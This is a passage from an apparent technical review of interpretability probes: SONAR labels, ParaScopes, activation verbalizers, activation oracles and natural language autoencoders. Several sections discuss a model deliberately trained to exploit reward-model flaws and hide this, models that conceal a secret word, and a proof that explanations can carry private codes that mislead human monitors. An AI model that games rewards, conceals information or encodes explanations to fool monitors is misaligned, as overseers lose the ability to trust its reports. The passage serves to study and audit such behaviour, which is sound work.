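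What the vector preserves depends on the training objective. With training on translation alone, the closest match to a sentence in another language was wrong 1.3% of the time. When the researchers gave equal weight to reproducing the original sentence, the score for word overlap between the original and the sentence decoded from its vector rose from 28.6 to 94.6 out of 100, but wrong matches rose to 15.9%. The final version stays close to the translation objective, with 1.4% wrong matches and an overlap score of 41.7. In one example of encoding and decoding, "early days" became "early stages" and "cautioned" became "warned".

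SONAR vectors are less reliable for small factual differences. When the candidates included sentences with an altered name, number or causal claim, wrong matches rose from 1.4% to 15.2%. For two older encoders, the rate was about 36%. A probe for the contents of a beaker has to distinguish "2 blue" from "3 blue", so with SONAR labels it might fail even if the state vector contains the exact amount.

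The decoder can cause the opposite problem. Duquenne and colleagues warn that it may use its own knowledge of language to restore information missing from the vector. A plausible detail in the decoded text is therefore weak evidence that the detail was in the probed model's activations.

### Two ways to read the next paragraph

*ParaScopes* uses SONAR to find out what Llama 3.2 3B's activations contain about a paragraph it has not yet written. The researchers had Llama write up to a million texts from prompts that gave a title and some topics. They saved the activations at the blank line before each paragraph, then tried to recover the paragraph from them in two ways.

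The first is a trained linear map into SONAR's space, followed by SONAR's decoder. The map's input is what the attention and feed-forward parts of the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers add to the activation. This input has 73,728 numbers and a SONAR vector has 1,024, so the map has about 75 million weights. The researchers trained it on 100,000 samples.

The second uses Llama itself and needs no training. A copy of the model receives a prompt containing only a blank line. The researchers replace the activations at that line with the saved ones and have the copy generate up to 128 tokens. This is a simple method related to those that use a model's own parts to describe activations in words.

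A third encoder, from the Qwen 3 family, measured how similar each output was to the original paragraph. GPT-4o-mini also graded the outputs for subject and detail. In the table, "related subject" means at least a neighbouring field, such as archaeology for history, and "moderate detail" means shared details with some supporting facts.

| Source of the text | Similarity | Related subject | Moderate detail |
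|---|---|---|---|
| Map into SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Blank-prompt copy with saved activations | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Blank prompt alone | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Blank prompt plus the first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Llama with the full earlier text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The SONAR map was better than the blank-prompt copy at finding the subject but worse at recovering details. A different judging encoder gave the same order, with 0.51 for the SONAR map, 0.44 for five revealed tokens and 0.33 for the copy. Encoding the original paragraphs with SONAR and decoding them again gave a similarity of 0.94, so SONAR's capacity doesn't explain the map's lack of detail.

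Two of the published examples show the difference. For a paragraph about finding one's migraine triggers, the SONAR map produced a repetitive one about managing migraines, while the copy produced fluent text about sleep. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the map produced text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while the copy produced text about a conference with placeholders for the year, place and field. The decoder probably made up "Cologne" and "2019", even though they look like details.

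### Only one method had training

The copy of Llama did worse than SONAR on similarity and subject, whereas one might expect it to do better if sharing a model inflated the score. This result is poor evidence against circularity, because the comparison changes much more than the source of the labels.

The most important difference is that the map was trained on 100,000 examples, from which it could learn both how Llama's activations relate to SONAR vectors and what paragraphs in this dataset are usually like. Even a map that ignored the activations could produce the average SONAR vector, which would probably resemble the test paragraphs more than text from a blank prompt does. The copy had no such training, and it had to interpret activations from the middle of a long text as though they followed a blank prompt.

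The two methods also use different decoders, and the copy receives activations from every layer. Because the copy has no label vectors, the gap between 76% and 43% can't measure the effect of replacing self-encoded labels with external ones. Measuring that effect would require training a second map from the same activations to Llama's own vectors for the same paragraphs.

Both methods could also score well on subject just because the activation contains information about what Llama has already written. If the earlier paragraphs are about migraines, the next one probably is too. The blank-prompt baselines don't have the earlier text, so they can't benefit from this.

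One experiment in *ParaScopes* had Gemma 2 9B write about one topic and then switch to an unrelated one, for instance from blockchain to Mayan architecture. The researchers applied the untrained method at each token near the switch and averaged the results over 20 pairs of topics. Similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the blank line and 0.48 at it. The activation at the blank line therefore contains some information about the coming paragraph that could not have come from a trained map or a SONAR label.

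### Is a different network independent?

SONAR shares no weights with Llama, but its label geometry could still be similar to Llama's. If the dot products between pairs of labels are the same in both networks, a probe with a penalty on large weights learns the same classifiers from either set of labels.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compare networks by their tables of dot products, which they call kernels. They propose that as networks become more capable, their kernels converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. They suggest three causes:

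- Few representations work well for many tasks at once.
- Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation.
- Training favours simple solutions.

They also show how this could happen in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. The dot products of its embeddings then approach, up to a constant, each pair's pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If "locked" and "closed" often occur together in text, every encoder trained this way will place them near each other. The proof assumes that each observation captures the underlying event completely, which sentences rarely do.

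Huh and colleagues measured less agreement between networks than their hypothesis might suggest. They took the nearest neighbours of each item in two networks and computed the share that the networks had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that indicates poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

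The evidence is stronger for pairs of text encoders, the relevant case for a probe with external labels. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from one encoder's space to another's without using any text encoded by both. Using two separate collections of up to a million vectors each, they trained a network to make translated vectors indistinguishable from real ones, to recover the original vectors when translating back, and to preserve the dot products between vectors.

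The encoders GTE and GTR come from different base models. Their vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity of 0.04 before translation from GTE to GTR and 0.75 after it. The translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates 91% of the time, and the best encoder pairs reached 100%. This translation could not work unless the two encoders arranged texts in similar ways.

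This result has limits. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of encoders. When one encoder was CLIP, which learned from images and captions together, accuracy never exceeded 72% and was close to zero for some pairs.

The same experiments show a simpler way for an external encoder to fail as a control. GTE and another encoder, E5, both come from the language model BERT. Without translation, their vectors for the same text had a cosine similarity of 0.68, and the closest candidate was the correct match essentially every time, so the two encoders still shared coordinates after separate further training. An encoder built from the probed model, or from the same base model, is therefore nearly a self-encoder, even though its weights differ.

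### Criticism of the convergence evidence

Three papers from 2026 question how much networks converge, mostly using pairs of image and language models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two artefacts in the usual measurements of similarity between networks. Networks with long vectors look similar by chance when there are few test items, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for both by repeating each measurement with the images and captions paired at random. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares whole tables of dot products. It stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours, which suggests that the networks became more alike in which items they placed close together,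 but not in how close they placed them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement is global as well as local. The researchers linked all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two trees shared. Agreement on these links also rose with the networks' ability. Agreement weakened at both scales when the researchers also required the distances to match.

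This distinction matters for probes because the weight penalty depends on the size of the dot products. Suppose two encoders both make "closed" the nearest neighbour of "locked", so a nearest-neighbour test gives the same result for both, but the dot product of the two labels is 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. With the first encoder, the penalty for opposite classifiers is 19 times the penalty for identical ones, as in the earlier example. With the second, it is only 3 times as large.

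*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two models agree on an item's nearest neighbours also depends on how many items there are. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images and captions, but 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not finer structure.

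Agreement between two networks of the same kind, however, stayed stable as the collection grew. SONAR and Llama were both trained on text, so this criticism is weak evidence that their geometries differ.

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also predicts similarity between separately trained text models, and attributes it to structure in the data. The paper reports experiments with small transformers trained on pairs of artificial languages that shared abstract rules for building a sentence but had different vocabularies and lower-level rules. Models trained on only one language each still had similar neighbourhoods for translated sentences, especially in the middle layers, and the similarity increased with the number of rules the languages shared. On this account, using a different network doesn't remove the similarity if the training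 texts are alike.

An external encoder is therefore a partial control. If a probe scores as well with SONAR labels as with self-encoded ones, its success doesn't depend on anything specific to the probed model's weights, though it may still depend on similarities that most text encoders learn. A lower score with SONAR labels might only mean that SONAR blurs a distinction the probed model makes clearly.

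### Inflation without a shared source

Studies that reconstruct images from brain activity show that external labels can inflate a score even when the probed system has nothing in common with the encoder. A person views a photograph in a scanner, a linear map predicts the photograph's CLIP vector from the scan, and an image model generates a picture from that prediction. The brain did not produce the labels, so there is no self-encoding.

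*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two such methods. Both produced convincing pictures on the dataset their developers had used. On a second dataset, whose test images belonged to different categories from the training images, the pictures still looked realistic but were often wrong. Even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic scene.

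The first dataset has about 30,000 brain samples per person, but its images fall into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. The same groups appear in the training and test data. To find out what the map had learned, Shirakawa and colleagues ran three checks:

- They compared each predicted vector with the correct label and the labels of all 8,859 training images. The correct label came first almost 0% of the time.
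- They removed one group at a time from training and asked which group a prediction was closest to. For many groups the map never chose the right one, although guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time.
- They shuffled the values of each voxel across the test scans, which destroyed the information about the images. When they generated five pictures per scan and kept the one most like the target, as one of the original studies had done, some results still looked convincing.

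A short derivation explains the first two results. For a linear map trained with a penalty on squared weights, the predicted label for a new scan is

*ŷ* = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m_N y_N*,

where *y*₁ to *y_N* are the training labels and each weight *m_i* depends on how the new scan relates to the training scans. Every prediction is a mixture of labels from training. If those labels form a few tight groups, predictions stay close to the groups, and the map works like a classifier with 40 classes. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

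A common way of scoring hides the problem. In pairwise identification, the researcher checks whether the prediction is closer to the correct label than to that of one other test item. Suppose the test items fall equally into *k* categories, and the prediction is right with probability *q* when the two items come from different categories but no better than chance when they come from the same one. The expected accuracy is

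0.5/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*q*.

With two categories and *q* = 1, this gives 75%. With 40 categories it gives nearly 99%, although the prediction identifies only the image's category. In the experiment with removed groups, pairwise accuracy was often above chance even where the map never identified the right group.

The scans do contain information about what the person saw, at least its category. But the labels and the generator together make recognising one of 40 familiar categories look like reconstructing a new image, which inflates the result. More varied labels can reduce the problem. In simulations with a fixed amount of training data, the map succeeded on new groups only when it had trained on many groups. The number it needed grew roughly in proportion to the dimension of the labels.

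The SONAR map in *ParaScopes* could have a milder form of this problem. Its 100,000 samples cover many subjects, but Llama wrote all of them from prompts of a similar form. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a map to predict the SONAR vector of an outline of the whole text. For an outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, the map produced "Discovery of small-scale dinosaurs". This output has roughly the right subject but the wrong facts, as one would expect from a mixture of familiar labels.

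The main results also fit this pattern, since the map usually found the subject but rarely the details. A test that included the training paragraphs among the candidates would show whether the map identifies the particular paragraph Llama is about to write or only its type. The blank-prompt copy had no training labels to mix, so this kind of collapse can't explain the details it recovered.

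## What happens when the model's own parts turn its activations into words?

Most of the probes described so far choose among labels that a researcher wrote in advance. Other tools turn an activation into words without such a list, usually by using parts of the probed model. The model then supplies both the activation and the vectors for the words, so the same doubt about circularity applies.

### The vocabulary as a set of labels

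The simplest of these tools is the logit lens. A language model ends with an output matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of every row with its final activation, and the highest scores become the likeliest tokens. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. The score of token *v* is

*s_v* = *u_vᵀ* norm(*h*),

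where *u_v* is the token's row and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output.

The logit lens is a bilinear probe with *W* fixed to the identity matrix and the model's output weights as label vectors. At the last layer, it reproduces the model's own prediction by construction. At earlier layers, it works only if those layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one, and they often don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT Neo. The paper's tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer.

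Such a tool can score very low even though it comes from the same model as the activation. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues used a newer version, the Jacobian lens, in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026). It replaces the identity matrix with an estimate of how small changes to the activation affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. Two language models moved through a grid and reasoned in writing before each step. The researchers cut the reasoning off at various tokens, made the model name its next move, and tried to predict that move from the activation at the cut. At the layers they had selected, predictions from the lens alone were correct 26.6% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where chance was 25%. Linear probes trained at the same layers reached 80.0% and 50.7%.

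A lens of this kind can output only single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to phrases, using a method close to the 2021 design. The frozen model processes a candidate phrase in isolation, and the method derives a direction from the result and compares it with the activation. The method also keeps the candidates fixed and swaps in a different activation to test whether the ranking depends on the activation at all.

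### A copy of the model as the reader

*Patchscopes* (2024) generalizes the logit lens. A researcher takes an activation from one prompt, inserts it at a chosen token and layer of a second prompt, and lets a model continue the text. If the second prompt ends with "The name of the city is", the continuation should name the city that the activation represents. *ParaScopes* uses a similar but simpler method with its blank-prompt copy of Llama. A verbalizer is a language model that reads activations and describes them in text.

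Patchscopes needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the probed model, which this literature calls the target. Latent interpretation tuning, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, does train the verbalizer. The training data come from conversations in which an instruction gives the assistant some trait, such as talking like a pirate. The verbalizer receives the activations from a conversation and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

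When a verbalizer writes "locked", its output weights for that word have a large dot product with its own final activation, so the label vectors are of the same kind as in the logit lens. But a whole language model, with its own knowledge of the world, now replaces the matrix *W*. The 2021 experiment relied on its classifier being too simple to work out the answer by itself, whereas a verbalizer might be able to.

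### Answering without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested how much of a verbalizer's success depends on the activations. They call information "privileged" if someone could get it by inspecting the target's internals but not by prompting it.

Their first test used a task from earlier verbalizer papers. The target reads a text about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name a related item, such as the currency. As a baseline, they gave the verbalizer's underlying model the text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

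| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Latent interpretation tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The Patchscopes scores are low even though the scoring favours that method. The researchers inserted each activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a success if any of the outputs contained the correct answer.

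Equal scores are consistent with two explanations for the answer "dollar". The target may have retrieved the currency, or its activations may have encoded only that the text was about the United States, and the verbalizer supplied the currency itself. In both cases the verbalizer used the activations, since it was never given the text and had no other way to identify the subject.

The second route is feasible. Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. Average accuracy was again 0.64. This is a new form of the word-overlap problem from Alchemy, because the activation still contains enough of the input for a capable model to answer the question.

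They also tested whether a model from one family could interpret activations from another. After latent interpretation tuning on Llama's activations, Ministral interpreted them with an average accuracy of 0.08, compared with 0.64 for Llama interpreting its own. In a one-layer test, Patchscopes' accuracy fell only from 0.12 to 0.08, but it was already low.

That collapse happened even though Ministral could answer the same questions from text 68% of the time. It had the facts but apparently couldn't recover the subject from Llama's activations. The result shows that a verbalizer, like the logit lens, depends on being able to read the target's coordinates. It doesn't show that Llama's answers about itself were wrong or that self-reading inflated its score. Two earlier papers report verbalizers that could interpret activations from a different model, so the failure may be specific to this training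 method.

### People who don't exist

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Millicent Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people with six attributes each, such as country of origin and favourite food. They fine-tuned the target on biographies and interviews, gave it prompts about a person, and asked the verbalizer for that person's attributes.

The dataset has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit stereotypes about the name. In the second, they are shuffled among the people, and in the third, they are invented as well. In two further tests with a larger set of invented people, the researchers also trained the verbalizer on the biographies. The table averages their accuracies over the six attributes.

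| Target has learned | Verbalizer has learned | Latent interpretation tuning | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped attributes | None of the facts | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled attributes | None of the facts | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Invented attributes | None of the facts | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invented attributes | The same facts | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| None of the facts | Invented attributes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

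The score on stereotyped attributes is weak evidence about the target, because a model with no information about these people can guess a country from a name. Shuffling the attributes removes that shortcut, and accuracy falls to almost zero. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched those facts.

The zeros in the third row are less informative than they look because the correct answers are made-up words. Even if the activation represented the attribute clearly, a verbalizer would have to produce a word it had never seen. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

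The last two rows are the most damaging. In the final row, the target was never trained on anything about these people, so a verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would have nothing to report. Yet the verbalizer scored slightly higher than when the target had learned the facts. Some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute has at most ten possible values in this dataset and Patchscopes gets one attempt per layer. But those guesses would also come from the verbalizer's training rather than the activation.

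### Facts that only the target has learned

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) replied with verbalizers trained on more varied data. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model that answers questions about activations inserted into it. Its training supplements the questions about assistants' traits with yes-or-no questions about a text and questions asking for the words just before or after the activation. The full training set has about a million examples.

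The researchers made their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA, with 100 people. They trained each oracle only on activations from the original model and then applied it to a copy that had learned the biographies, so the oracle had never encountered the facts. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%.

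Neither stereotypes nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain that gain. It is still a small part of what the fine-tuned target models had learned, since they could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about the same people. But they dropped to near chance on yes-or-no versions, so Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations may not encode the facts robustly.

They also tested models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle that had never seen these models' activations in training named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The word was absent from the prompts, so reconstructing the text would not reveal it. The oracles often guess wrongly, and they answer even when they have little evidence.

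### Scoring an explanation by reconstruction

A question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model suspects that it is being tested, a verbalizer can produce a plausible "yes" from the question alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) avoids this by using the same general prompt for every activation. The method needs no reference answers because it scores each explanation by whether a second model can recover the activation from it.

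A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts:

- The verbalizer is a copy of the target. It receives an activation *h* from layer *l* in place of a word and writes an explanation *z* of a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor consists of the target's first *l* layers followed by a learned affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus an offset. It reads *z* and outputs a vector.

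If *E_l*(*z*) is the activation at the last token after those layers have read *z*, the reconstruction is

*ĥ* = *A E_l*(*z*) + *b*.

This is very close to the 2021 embedder, which passed a sentence through the probed network to get a label vector. Here the explanation is the label, and the target's own layers turn it into the vector that the method compares with *h*. Unlike with the 2021 embedder, the encoder's weights change during training, and the verbalizer writes the text.

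Training begins with summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 describes the features of a text that matter most for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The two then train together. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation *h*, and reinforcement learning favours those whose reconstructions *ĥ* have the smallest squared error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style.

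Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Those figures measure how well the explanation works for this reconstructor. Training favours an explanation when the reconstructor can use it to reduce the error, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) also notes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves stress that nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be true, so they looked for other evidence.

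Some of that evidence is causal. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the explanation to mouse words, reconstructed an activation vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers.

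These edits show that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that affect the target as the words would suggest. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original words were right, since adding a "mouse" vector could produce a mouse rhyme whether or not the model had planned to use "rabbit". Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar objection to the reward test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The edited vector may only have the same effect as telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalised, which would leave open whether the original state was a belief about rewards.

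Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that explanations make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

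Their audit of a deliberately misaligned model raises the same problem as PersonaQA. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of those flaws. Auditing agents using an NLA could identify the root cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data, and the NLA's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study.

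But the NLA in this test started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned what was in the documents, as the researchers acknowledge. This is the arrangement in the fourth row of the PersonaQA table, where target and verbalizer have learned the same facts. NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models in this way, though they did mention the model's specific biases, which suggests that the activations mattered anyway. Which copy the information came from may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it does matter for a claim about what the model was representing at a particular token.

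In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) offer cleaner evidence. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models that had learned to conceal a secret word, and had an NLA describe the difference. The explanations revealed the word for most of the models. Subtraction removes much of what the two models' activations have in common, including information about the prompt, so the NLA is unlikely to have copied the word from the prompt.

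### Rebuilding an activation from copied words

The reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that produced the activation. If an explanation quotes the input, those layers can process nearly the same words again and produce nearly the same vector. The explanation would then score highly, but a reader would learn only what was in the input.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the input, without an explanation. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that reads the activations at 12 consecutive tokens. A reconstructor can therefore get most of the NLA's score from a short quotation of the input.

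That NLA did quote from its input, sharing a run of 11.2 tokens with it on average. The standard version, which reads a single activation, shared only 2.8, so it probably didn't rely on long quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw partial copying, but they point out that an explanation of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a longer context in full.

### False words that the reconstructor understands

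An NLA can also pass the reconstruction test with words that mislead a human reader. Suppose the verbalizer outputs "locked" whenever the activation represents an unlocked door, and the reconstructor has learned to turn "locked" back into that activation. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the explanation is false.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a short proof. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. The new pair computes

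(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Every reconstruction score stays the same, however much σ scrambles the meaning, so no score of this kind can guarantee that a person will understand the explanation correctly. The proof doesn't show that training produces such pairs. The summaries at the start and the penalty for changing style both push towards ordinary English.

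Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly. These tests would detect a code that depends on word order or exact phrasing, but they would miss one in which "the door is locked" means that the door is unlocked. A paraphrase or a French translation would keep the false meaning, which the reconstructor has learned to reverse.

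*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether reconstruction depends on the individual claims in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. It changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and counted the claim as grounded if the reconstruction got worse by more than a threshold. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold).

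This is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Separate probes were also about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject, so many of the details were probably missing from the activation. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mainly on the gist rather than the details.

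### Swapping the reconstructor

Dingeto then built small artificial settings, a story and a marketplace, by filling slots in templates, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five runs of standard training, the two parts developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. One code occupied a slot the target had not yet read, so the words there could not have described the activation and instead carried other information.

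To test whether the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on this verbalizer's output. In the slots with codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

This experiment comes closer than any other on verbalizers to changing only the source of the label vectors. It keeps the activations and explanations the same and changes only the network that turns text into vectors. The drop is inflation in the sense used here, and it comes from training the verbalizer and reconstructor together. A reconstructor that starts as a copy of the target need not share a code with any particular verbalizer.

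Small networks trained on templates may be more prone to such codes than large models that start from fluent summaries. Denamganaï tried swapping reconstructors between released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. He used the same reconstructor to convert an explanation and a candidate description of the conversation into vectors, then scored the candidate by their cosine similarity. When Gemma's reconstructor encodes a Qwen explanation and the candidate, neither vector comes from Qwen, so both are external labels.

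For Qwen's explanations, the foreign reconstructor did no worse than the original, so scoring in the target's own space gave them no detectable advantage in this test. For Gemma's, the original did better when the correct description kept its exact wording, which suggests that this pair shares some private conventions.

### Choosing between similar descriptions

The same experiment measured how useful the explanations are. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen and 93 with Gemma, Denamganaï had a language model write a true description and eight false ones that changed one or two claims, for example from trademark to copyright. Various readers then tried to rank the true description above the false ones. Their scores are gains, where 0% means the evidence was no more useful than evidence from a different conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

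Readers of Qwen's explanations gained 58% to 74% when the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations. When the alternatives were the altered descriptions, a language model acting as judge gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge gained 92% to 100% when given the transcript. Comparisons that used a reconstructor showed gains of up to 28% at first, but no significant gain once Denamganaï reworded the true description, so the initial gains probably came from matching words.

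The ranking resembles that of the SONAR map in *ParaScopes*, which usually recovered a paragraph's subject but rarely its details. Here the results with the foreign reconstructor rule out private codes as the main cause, at least for Qwen. Other ways of reading the activation didn't help the judge much either. An activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%.

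Some questions can't be answered from transcripts, so Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. He established the truth by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe with symbolic labels could decode this information from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little from them once he had removed a shortcut that relied on knowing the answers.

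He also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA from implausible explanations instead of sensible summaries. Its reconstructions explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the standard version's 0.70, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

### When the explanation beats the text

The text-only baseline that did well against earlier verbalizers doesn't always win. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. They gave it either the document or NLA explanations of a few activations from that document. Across 32 ways of phrasing the request, Qwen was almost always more accurate with the explanations.

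The researchers call this latent knowledge, which the model uses to predict text but can't report when asked. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the comparison favours the NLA in one respect. Its verbalizer had first trained on descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, which may have taught it to comment on such things. A fairer baseline would be a copy of Qwen trained on the same descriptions and given the document. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better from the documents than Qwen did, so a good enough reader can find the answers in the text.

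More training did not always make the explanations more useful. Scores on every test rose over the first 100 steps, but those for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information of little use to the reconstructor with information that helps it more.

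The researchers had more success with a reward for factual accuracy. A language model checked the claims in each explanation against the text and rewarded the true ones. Adding this reward for the last 50 training steps made the explanations substantially more accurate. When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. One described a list of music genres as a "music listing involving release or artist context".

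## Which tests separate decoded content from label geometry?

If an experiment uses no label vectors, label geometry can't explain its result. One such experiment is the 2021 swap of activations between two Alchemy texts.

### Splicing in a second empty beaker

The experiment used a version of Alchemy with computer-generated instructions, so that a program could check whether each output made sense. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on this version and then took these steps:

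1. They wrote two texts with the same opening description. One ends by draining beaker 1 completely, the other by draining beaker 2.
2. They encoded both texts.
3. In the encoding of the first text, they replaced the vectors for the description of beaker 2 with the vectors for the same words in the second text. The words are identical, so the vectors can differ only because of the final instruction.
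4. They had the decoder write the next instruction from this mixed encoding.

No real text produces the mixed encoding. If the vectors for a beaker's description represent its current contents, the model should behave as though both beakers were empty, so it should not drain, pour or mix either of them. The table shows the percentage of outputs consistent with each beaker being empty and with both being empty.

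| Encoding | Beaker 1, BART | Beaker 1, T5 | Beaker 2, BART | Beaker 2, T5 | Both, BART | Both, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 96.2 | 93.0 | 21.6 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 37.9 |
| Second text | 24.1 | 37.9 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 16.1 | 29.1 |
| Mixed | 86.7 | 86.8 | 64.8 | 84.5 | 57.7 | 75.4 |

With the mixed encoding, far more outputs were consistent with both beakers being empty. The columns for beaker 2 show how much of the effect comes from the copied vectors. For BART, the second text raises consistency from 21.6% to 87.7%, and the splice alone raises it to 64.8%, or about 65% of that increase. For T5, the splice accounts for 94% of the increase. The rest of BART's effect presumably comes from tokens the researchers didn't copy, such as those in the instruction to drain beaker 2.

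The description's vectors must therefore contain something about the draining, and the decoder must use it.

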